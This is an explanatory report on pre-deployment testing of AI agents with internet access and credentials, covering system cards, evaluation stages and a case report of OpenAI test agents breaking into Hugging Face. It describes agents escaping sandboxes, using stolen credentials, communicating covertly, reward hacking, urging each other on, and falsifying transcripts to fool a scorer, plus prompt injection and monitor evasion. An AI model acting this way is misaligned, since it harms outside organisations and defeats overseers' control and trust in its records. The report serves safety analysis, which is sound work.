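# Are frontier AI models tested enough before they get internet access and credentials?

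## What internet access and credentials let a model do, and when testing happens

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent can look something up, run a program, read the output, correct its mistakes and continue, sometimes for days. People now use frontier models, the most capable current models, as agents for programming, research and office work.

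To do such work, an agent needs a connection to other computers, often through the open internet, and usually credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that let their holder act on an account or system. With this access a model can do harm directly, for example by making a wrong bank transfer, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window does harm only if somebody acts on it. Developers therefore test their models and add safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions. They describe both in a system card, the report they publish with a model. Whether the testing is good enough became a pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real systems, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

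### How an agent pays an invoice

An assistant that reads a company's email and pays its invoices has two parts, a model and a harness. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Strands Agents' *Lesson 1*, a tutorial for people who build such systems, writes this as "agent = model + harness".

On Monday an employee types a request to pay whatever falls due this week. The harness sends the model a block of text containing the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, a list of the available tools and the history so far. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format. Here the call asks for a search of the inbox. The harness, not the model, performs the search. It reads the call, logs in to the mail server with a credential,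 adds the search result to the block of text and sends the whole block back to the model.

In the next round, the model makes a tool call to open an attachment and receives a cleaning firm's invoice for £1,840. It then retrieves the firm's entry in the supplier list, compares the account numbers, and issues a payment order. The harness passes the order to the bank, which returns a reference number. The model then tells the employee that the bill is paid, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool call.

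A model produces only text, so an agent can act on the world only through its harness. Osmani points out in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a harness can run only the tools its makers have written code for. Developers get around this by supplying one very general tool, a command line on which the model can run programs it has written. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, ranks such tools as the most powerful that coding agents have. Unlike a tool that only pays invoices, a command line can do whatever the model can write a program for, so people can no longer learn much about what the agent might do from its list of tools. The limits then have to come from the network, the credentials and the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the agent's actions away from real systems.

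The employee's request and the cleaning firm's email reach the model in the same block of text, so the model has to distinguish instructions from information.

### Levels of access

With no network access, the assistant can work only on what somebody puts into its sandbox. An employee could copy in a folder of invoices and get back a list of payments to make by hand. An allowlist gives the assistant access only to approved sites, such as the mail server, the bank and the accounting service. With broader, read-only access to the open web, it could check a supplier's address or look up a tax rule. The broadest setting also lets it act on the open web, where it can fill in forms, open accounts, upload files and buy things.

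OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers much the same levels as settings. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Agent internet access*, cloud tasks start with the internet off. The user can allow access to a list of sites or to the whole internet, and can also limit the agent to requests that fetch information. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Securing Codex CLI* that the list controls where the agent can connect, while the request filter controls what it can do once connected. GitHub, which hosts software projects, puts its own agent behind a firewall by default, on the grounds that unexpected behaviour or malicious instructions could leak code.

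In practice the levels overlap. OpenAI's ready-made allowlist for software work includes GitHub and other sites where anyone can publish, so an agent confined to approved sites can still read what strangers write. Fetching a page also sends the page's address to the site's owner, and that address can contain information. Credentials can also let an agent reach more sites. In Anthropic's cloud service for its coding agent, Claude Code, when a user stores a key for a site, the agent can generally reach that site even if the network setting would otherwise block it.

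Credentials also come in levels. Without any, the assistant sees only what the public sees. A read-only credential lets it open the mailbox and look at the bank balance but change nothing. A write credential lets it send email and make payments. An administrator credential lets it change the rules for everybody, such as by adding suppliers, raising payment limits or creating users. A credential can also allow more than its label suggests. Mailboxes receive password-reset links and confidential attachments, so permission to read one may give access to many other accounts.

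Security engineers respond with least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the invoice assistant, that might mean a credential that can pay only existing suppliers, up to £5,000, and expires on Friday. Anthropic's service partly follows this rule. A relay adds the stored key to each request after the request has left the agent's machine, so the agent can use the key without seeing it. A similar relay for GitHub blocks requests to delete a branch (a parallel version of a project's code) and requests about projects that the user has not attached to the session. It does not limit which branches the agent can update; users who want that limit must set it on GitHub. Hiding a key stops an agent from leaking it, but does not stop the agent from using it to make a bad payment.

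### Four routes to harm

A user can misuse the agent. An employee might invent a supplier and tell the assistant to pay it, or a criminal might point a capable agent at somebody else's network. The harm a user can do this way depends heavily on the agent's access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post from September 2026, describes a model that, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

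A third party can manipulate the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file to take over an agent that reads it. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains a command that, if Codex runs it, sends some of the user's work to a stranger's server. This attack requires the agent to read the stranger's text, have access to something private, and be able to send it out. An allowlist that omits the stranger's server stops the agent from sending data there, but the agent can still read the malicious report because GitHub is an approved site. The invoice assistant is more exposed than Codex because anyone who knows the company's email address can send it text.

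The agent can exceed its scope, meaning the systems it is authorised to use and the actions it is authorised to take, in order to finish a task, even if nobody intends harm. For example, if the cleaning firm's website requires a login, the assistant might find a colleague's password in an old email and use it. Developers have seen behaviour of this general kind. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic on rare cases in which its model Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that the company judged to have had minimal real-world impact, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

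OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had told to post its results only in the company's chat system. The benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a point at which earlier models had given up, and then posted publicly. If that pattern is general, overreach will become a bigger problem as models become more capable.

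Finally, the agent can make a mistake while staying within its permissions. It might pay an invoice twice, or read 1.840 euros on a German bill as less than two euros instead of 1,840. When its commands got stuck, one of OpenAI's long-running models issued another that would have killed every process it had the right to kill on that machine, but the command timed out. More capable models should make fewer plain errors, which is a good reason to count these errors separately from overreach.

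The table sets out what each kind of access adds, with the invoice assistant in mind.

| Route to harm | Reading the web | Acting on the web | Read-only credential | Write or administrator credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses the agent | Research on a target | Fraud or intrusion against outsiders | Private records to copy | Payments in the company's name; as administrator, new accounts to hide behind |
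| A third party manipulates it | More places to hide instructions | More ways to send data out | Something worth stealing | Direct control of money or systems |
| It exceeds its scope | Ideas for getting past an obstacle | Outside services to use as shortcuts | Passwords and files it was never supposed to use | Power to remove the obstacle, such as a payment limit |
| It makes a mistake | False or outdated facts | Posts and orders it cannot take back | Confidential figures in the wrong reply | Wrong payments; as administrator, damage to every user |

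An agent without network access or credentials can still give bad advice or damage the files in its sandbox, but it can't do most of what the table lists unless it escapes the sandbox.

### The stages of a model's life

In training, a developer has the model attempt huge numbers of tasks, many of which involve running code or using other tools, and reinforces whatever scores well. Training also leads to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that a model at this stage may not have completed its safety training.

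Internal evaluation overlaps with training. Capability evaluations test what a model can do when it tries, and propensity evaluations test what it tends to do when it has the chance. Testers often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They want to see the model's full ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists this aim among the features they share.

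Measuring a model's full ability can require removing protections. Anthropic explained at the time that the models in its July incidents had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a general release. Internet access can therefore be riskier during an evaluation than in ordinary use after release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet connection in those tests to a misconfiguration, and adds that the model in a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was given internet access deliberately.

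The next stage is staff use, in which employees use the model for real tasks. The developer may then give partner access to outside testers or a few vetted customers, and later release the model to the public. Pre-deployment testing means the tests run before any move to a wider stage, so a model that has passed the tests for staff use may not yet have undergone most of its release tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage, according to a detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests look for specific failures, such as evading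 security restrictions, and others replay records of staff coding sessions. After passing this review, the model can access the internet and the company's chat system, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI waits until it is preparing a public release to run the larger set of alignment and safety evaluations, recheck the model's robustness with automated attacks and, for its most capable models, bring in outside testers.

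A model can therefore have internet access for some time before any release test is complete. Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Outsiders see little of this period, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes specific disclosures to address that. OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models at this stage, with the same misuse classifiers it uses for the public. Still, a newer and less tested model may already be working online inside the company, while a customer's cloud task in Codex starts with internet access off.

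Until the summer of 2026, a model's first contact with the internet could come even earlier, during training. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use internet-capable tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all training runs with tools. OpenAI has since moved frontier training offline, but in September a model in training briefly got a limited internet connection.

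### Three questions about adequacy

A developer who calls a model adequately tested is making three separate claims, and can be right about one and wrong about the others.

Tests need to cover the specific ways a model could cause harm. Testing whether an assistant can read invoices doesn't show whether it would obey a command hidden in one. Results for different routes to harm can point in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent without its production safeguards. Yet it did about as well as its predecessor or better on each of the card's prompt-injection evaluations. Tests also need to give the model the same access it will have in use. Good behavior with a read-only mailbox and a simulated bank doesn't show how a model will behave with an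 administrator's password.

Passing a test is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed it. Short tests can miss what happens on the second day of a task, and a few hundred trials can miss a rare failure. A model that recognises or suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may also behave differently than it would in normal use. After OpenAI's long-running model went into limited use by staff, employees saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring and adversarial audits to look for others.

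OpenAI paused access for the long-running model, wrote new tests based on its failures and then restored limited access, but those failures came to light in use, after the model already had access. Written policies have tended to set the checkpoint late. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needed safeguards before deployment, and only a "Critical" rating required them during development as well. Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments likewise promises thorough testing before new models are released, but that promise does not cover what a model may access before then. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* does describe a review before internal deployment.

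OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for an earlier check, with developers required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable, high-impact failures.

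## What developers say they test: system cards and surveys of them

Most of what outsiders know about pre-deployment testing comes from system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one for a new flagship model in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eight days later and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

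OpenAI largely evaluates GPT-6.2 Astra by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is therefore the best source on how the tests work.

### What OpenAI tested on GPT-6 Astra

To test for misuse, OpenAI had other models write prompts meant to get Astra to give dangerous help. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar tricks. In a harder version, the attacker adapted to Astra's answers, and Astra passed only if it stayed safe on every attempt. OpenAI also gave Astra harmful requests to carry out with tools and graded its actions as well as its final reply.

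OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection with its own automated attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, tried 1,810 more, with goals such as stealing data and moving money. Astra resisted both sets better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would exceed its scope when it met an obstacle. In one test, an automated reviewer refused to let Astra run a command. In another, Astra met an access-denied message or a similar warning. In a third, OpenAI gave Astra very hard capture-the-flag tasks and planted an easier flag on a neighbouring system that Astra had no authority to attack. Astra did not try to get round the reviewer's refusals or go after the planted flags, but it sometimes tried to get round the warnings. OpenAI wrote the reviewer and warning tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have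 practised on them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also contributed a scope test. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, and in some runs Astra attacked outsiders in that simulation.

Plain mistakes get less separate attention. The closest test puts Astra in workplace software, such as email and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and items that are easy to confuse. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong. Under the default rules about when to ask the user for approval, 3.0% of Astra's runs ended badly, against 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sorts the bad outcomes by type, such as unauthorised transactions or leaked data, not by cause. A payment that Astra sent to the wrong supplier by accident could therefore be counted in the same category as one it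 deliberately made without permission.

The most realistic test is probably a replay of past work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records, kept each conversation up to its last turn and had Astra continue it, while another model supplied the tools' responses. To check realism, OpenAI showed a judge model a genuine record next to a replayed one and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious misbehaviour, about half as many as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it flagged searches for credentials more often.

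All the tests in the table preceded Astra's public release, and OpenAI published results for each.

| Route to harm | Test | Internet | Credentials | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses the agent | Prompts that push for dangerous help | Not involved | Not involved | OpenAI |
| A third party manipulates it | Instructions hidden in what the agent reads | Unspecified | Unspecified | OpenAI, Gray Swan |
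| A third party manipulates it | A message board full of improper instructions | Simulated | Unspecified | OpenAI |
| It exceeds its scope | A refusal or warning that blocks the task | Unspecified | Unspecified | OpenAI |
| It exceeds its scope | An easier flag on an unauthorised system | Unspecified | Practice accounts | OpenAI |
| It exceeds its scope | Hacking exercises with the internet apparently left on | Simulated | Simulated | UK AISI |
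| It exceeds its scope or makes a mistake | Replayed staff coding tasks | Simulated | Simulated | OpenAI |
| It makes a mistake or exceeds its scope | Ambiguous tasks in workplace software | Unspecified | Unspecified | OpenAI |

OpenAI does not describe any of these tests as using a live connection or a real account. Until recently, AISI's hacking tests gave models internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI stopped this after Claude Mythos 5's actions during one test affected real people and organisations. Simulation removes that danger but makes the results harder to interpret. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced what Astra did.

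If testers keep to simulations, staff use is a model's first trial with live internet and working credentials. OpenAI partly treats it as a trial. It began with a restricted period before letting more employees use Astra as a coding agent, and it drew on that experience when designing the safeguards for the public. The alignment tests that OpenAI runs before staff use can now block that step. These tests matter more to access than anything in the table, but OpenAI doesn't name them or give a pass mark in its account of internal deployment.

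### The November models

Some of OpenAI's results had got worse by November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and adjusted when it refuses. Mowshowitz argues that a flat alignment score is bad news because tests become more misleading as models improve. That is a fair worry, though flat scores alone cannot show whether it is true.

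Anthropic covers many of the same topics for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through sections on prompt injection against agents, influence campaigns, impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and behaviour during pilot use, among others. It also goes through one on whether the model will publish harmful content to the public libraries from which programmers download code. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. AISI and METR contributed findings.

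Recent failures have shaped several of these tests. OpenAI wrote its planted-flag test in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, and AISI based its exercises on cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. A developer would be negligent not to test for known failures, but a good score partly shows that the model no longer repeats its predecessor's recent failures, which is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

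### How a result decides access

Only a few results in a system card are used in a formal rule about access. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models on three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two ratings are High and Critical, and only Critical requires safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

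OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example. OpenAI had treated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, it determined that Astra might reach Critical. Before it was certain, it encrypted the stored copies of the model and restricted access to them. It also monitored every run in which Astra used tools, with staff on call who could stop the work, and paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules. On 3 September it confirmed the Critical rating and began the public release, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users.

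OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a possibility, since proof could have taken months. But there was work to pause, so Astra must already have been running when the finding came. The finding also did not keep Astra from the public for long. In this framework, a model's rating determines which safeguards it needs, and even a model with the highest rating can go on general sale within weeks if OpenAI judges those safeguards sufficient.

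The ratings also measure only what a model can do. Astra would have received the same rating whether it attacked the planted flag in every run or in none. This is a large gap for an agent with a company's credentials, because overreach and mistakes depend mostly on what a model tends to do. The alignment tests done before staff use the model may fill some of this gap.

Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, relies more on an overall argument. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report that weighs its models' abilities against its safeguards. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". It gave four reasons:

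- experience with earlier models gave little cause for alarm;
- tests had found no dangerous, consistent goals;
- the model was unlikely to have been able to subvert those tests;
- its abilities were limited, especially on long software tasks.

The last reason weakens with every new model. Anthropic's August edition relies on eight claims for the same subject, and lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. By the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk one step since February, to "low".

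When a developer decides that a model has not crossed a threshold, outsiders have difficulty telling what result would have changed that decision. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams worked on biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that Anthropic never made clear what higher number would have crossed it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic reached the wrong conclusion on automated research, and cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up the company's own research and development by a factor of about 1.9. Without a cutoff set in advance, neither side can use the result to settle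 the disagreement.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. Its tests have alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case review before external release. For the more advanced levels in AI research, the review also applies to large-scale internal use.

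All three frameworks assume that the developer stays in control of the model after release. Developers give up that control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, as several Chinese companies do with their best models. Whoever downloads the weights chooses the harness, the internet connection and the credentials, and can remove the safeguards. The developer of such a model can act on a bad test result only before releasing it.

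### How long outside testers had

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an assessment by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo had three days with the model, and on two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's chain of thought. It found little misbehaviour, but 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

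SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, had longer with the next version. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November. It had 18 days from first access to final report, including a week with the versions closest to launch. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

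SecureBio's testing during those 18 days led OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. In one test, it asked for help getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' screening. With all safeguards on, the system refused every time. With the biology classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. With the classifiers on, the test could not show that the model itself had almost stopped refusing these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. That result doesn't show how well the fix works on other requests, but without the outside test, the fault might have reached customers with special access.

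AISI published its results on one hacking test only after both models were released. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it with their cyber safeguards off. The report appeared on 1 December, two weeks after one model's release and almost three months after the other's. AISI may have given OpenAI the results much earlier, but customers deciding before 1 December whether to give either model a password did not have them.

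The pace of releases limits how much longer anyone can spend testing a model. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and replaced the model within ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

### How much developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their safety testing than most agent developers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The index classed 13 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent at work. The index's first edition (Casper et al., 2025) covered 67 agents and found outside safety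 evaluations for fewer than one in ten. The two samples differ too much to show a trend.

These counts measure disclosure. A company can test thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps for legal or security reasons, so the 25 agents may have been tested. But a customer choosing among them usually has to take the developer's word for it. Most of the agents also run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their makers can point to that model's system card, but the card contains little about a different company's harness and the permissions it grants.

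A published result is better evidence, since it shows that somebody ran a test and lets others criticise it. It does not show that the test was hard enough, and developers choose which results to feature most prominently. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the planted-flag test, in which Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases. The system card also includes AISI's exercises, in which Astra went beyond its target. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

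Developers can also use a card's test results as evidence about a slightly different system. OpenAI generally treated its safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that gives the same model more computing power, and tested Pro separately only where it expected a material difference. That is reasonable if the differences are small, but a new agent product can greatly change a model's access without changing the model. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card for dots, a product consisting of always-on agents powered by Astra and "built to handle everything".

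## Case report: OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Agents in the test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". On the same day, 26 August, OpenAI also published a longer technical report, and three outside investigators to whom it had given access published their own.

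The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a specified flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve the flag. The instructions ruled out any other method.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never meant to release it. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

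### Notes between agents

The trouble began in training, with tasks that no agent could complete. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet, which it could not reach. After a long search for a solution, it tried to get online by attacking an internal store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach. The attack failed. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking other agents to upload a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. They could do this without an attack because the shared credential OpenAI had given them all for installing software also let them leave notes.

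Some training runs did have restricted internet access. On 13 May, an agent in one of them used a stranger's access token, which was already public, to search Hugging Face for a missing file. On 26 May, agents in another run found six such tokens and used them to create their own material on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that these incidents led to the July intrusion, but its agents were using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face about two months before they broke into it.

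Also on 26 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed forbidden internet use and activity on the message board around that time, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the board.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route through the network. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

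### An outage and a restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package store and it went down. The responders found an administrator account that no staff member had created, and other signs of a takeover. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. A rebuilt store was running by 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect.

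The responders found the hole, closed it and told the supplier within about two days, which would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in. But they treated the outage as a software fault, when the agents' behavior was also a problem. The agents had attacked the store to get something from it, and the repair would not change that goal. OpenAI accepts that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment or alignment.

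The repair seemed to hold on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, an agent reached a public website, and by the end of that day the agents had a new message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the restart involved tens of thousands of agents or more, many of which ran for several days. The agents should have been unable to communicate, but they shared one package store. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, but this time the agents could leave messages without logging in, so a narrower credential would not have stopped them either. OpenAI would also have had to separate the agents from one another inside the store.

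### The intrusion

On 9 July an agent took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the open internet. The agents could now work from a system outside OpenAI, although Modal's own platform was not affected. The next day an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board.

On 11 July an agent tricked a Hugging Face server into revealing some of the company's credentials. Later that day another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time. Within 13 hours the agents had administrator-level control in several of the company's clusters (groups of linked servers). They ran code on dozens of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and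 a half days, The Decoder reported. The company shut the agents out on 13 July.

Some agents then turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool OpenAI used. A third model took part that day, using keys that earlier agents had left behind. It came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages and did not intend to release it.

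Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the break-in. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

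The agents' attack on OpenAI therefore triggered the alert that exposed them, six days after their attack on Hugging Face had ended. If they had left OpenAI's network alone, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

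The reward hacking began in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced this kind of behavior. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding system had become more common over one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI tries to fix faulty exercises, but says that the scale of training makes it hard to catch them all.

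This model then faced many ExploitGym tasks that it could not do honestly. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than any of its products does, to see the most they could achieve. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board, but it is hard to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, because agents rarely gave up and kept working on tasks they could not solve.

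The communication probably grew out of how OpenAI deliberately trains models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool improvised a substitute during training and earned rewards for that too. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level over the run that OpenAI examined, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

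Once the agents could communicate, they could also persuade one another to act. One agent was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

These explanations fit the record well, but OpenAI worked them out afterwards, and it says only that the rewards in training "may have contributed". A firmer test would be to retrain the model without the faulty rewards and see whether the behaviour disappeared. The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger, because the gap between 22% and 93% is large.

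### What the agents were after

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered a list of questions agreed with the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and the contents of the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

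Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers from Hugging Face. But they had read the benchmark's published paper, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by cheating. From then on, they spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

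OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Any agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. Because 97 and 89 are so close, the order of the motives is less certain than the fact that nearly all of these agents were trying to cheat.

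The agents' interest in the scorer is more worrying for testers than theft would have been, because an agent trying to fool a scorer has a reason to falsify the record of its own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false output that agents had inserted. All the cases investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents seldom showed signs of trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. But the agents were building tools to alter the transcripts that testers rely on to learn what an agent did.

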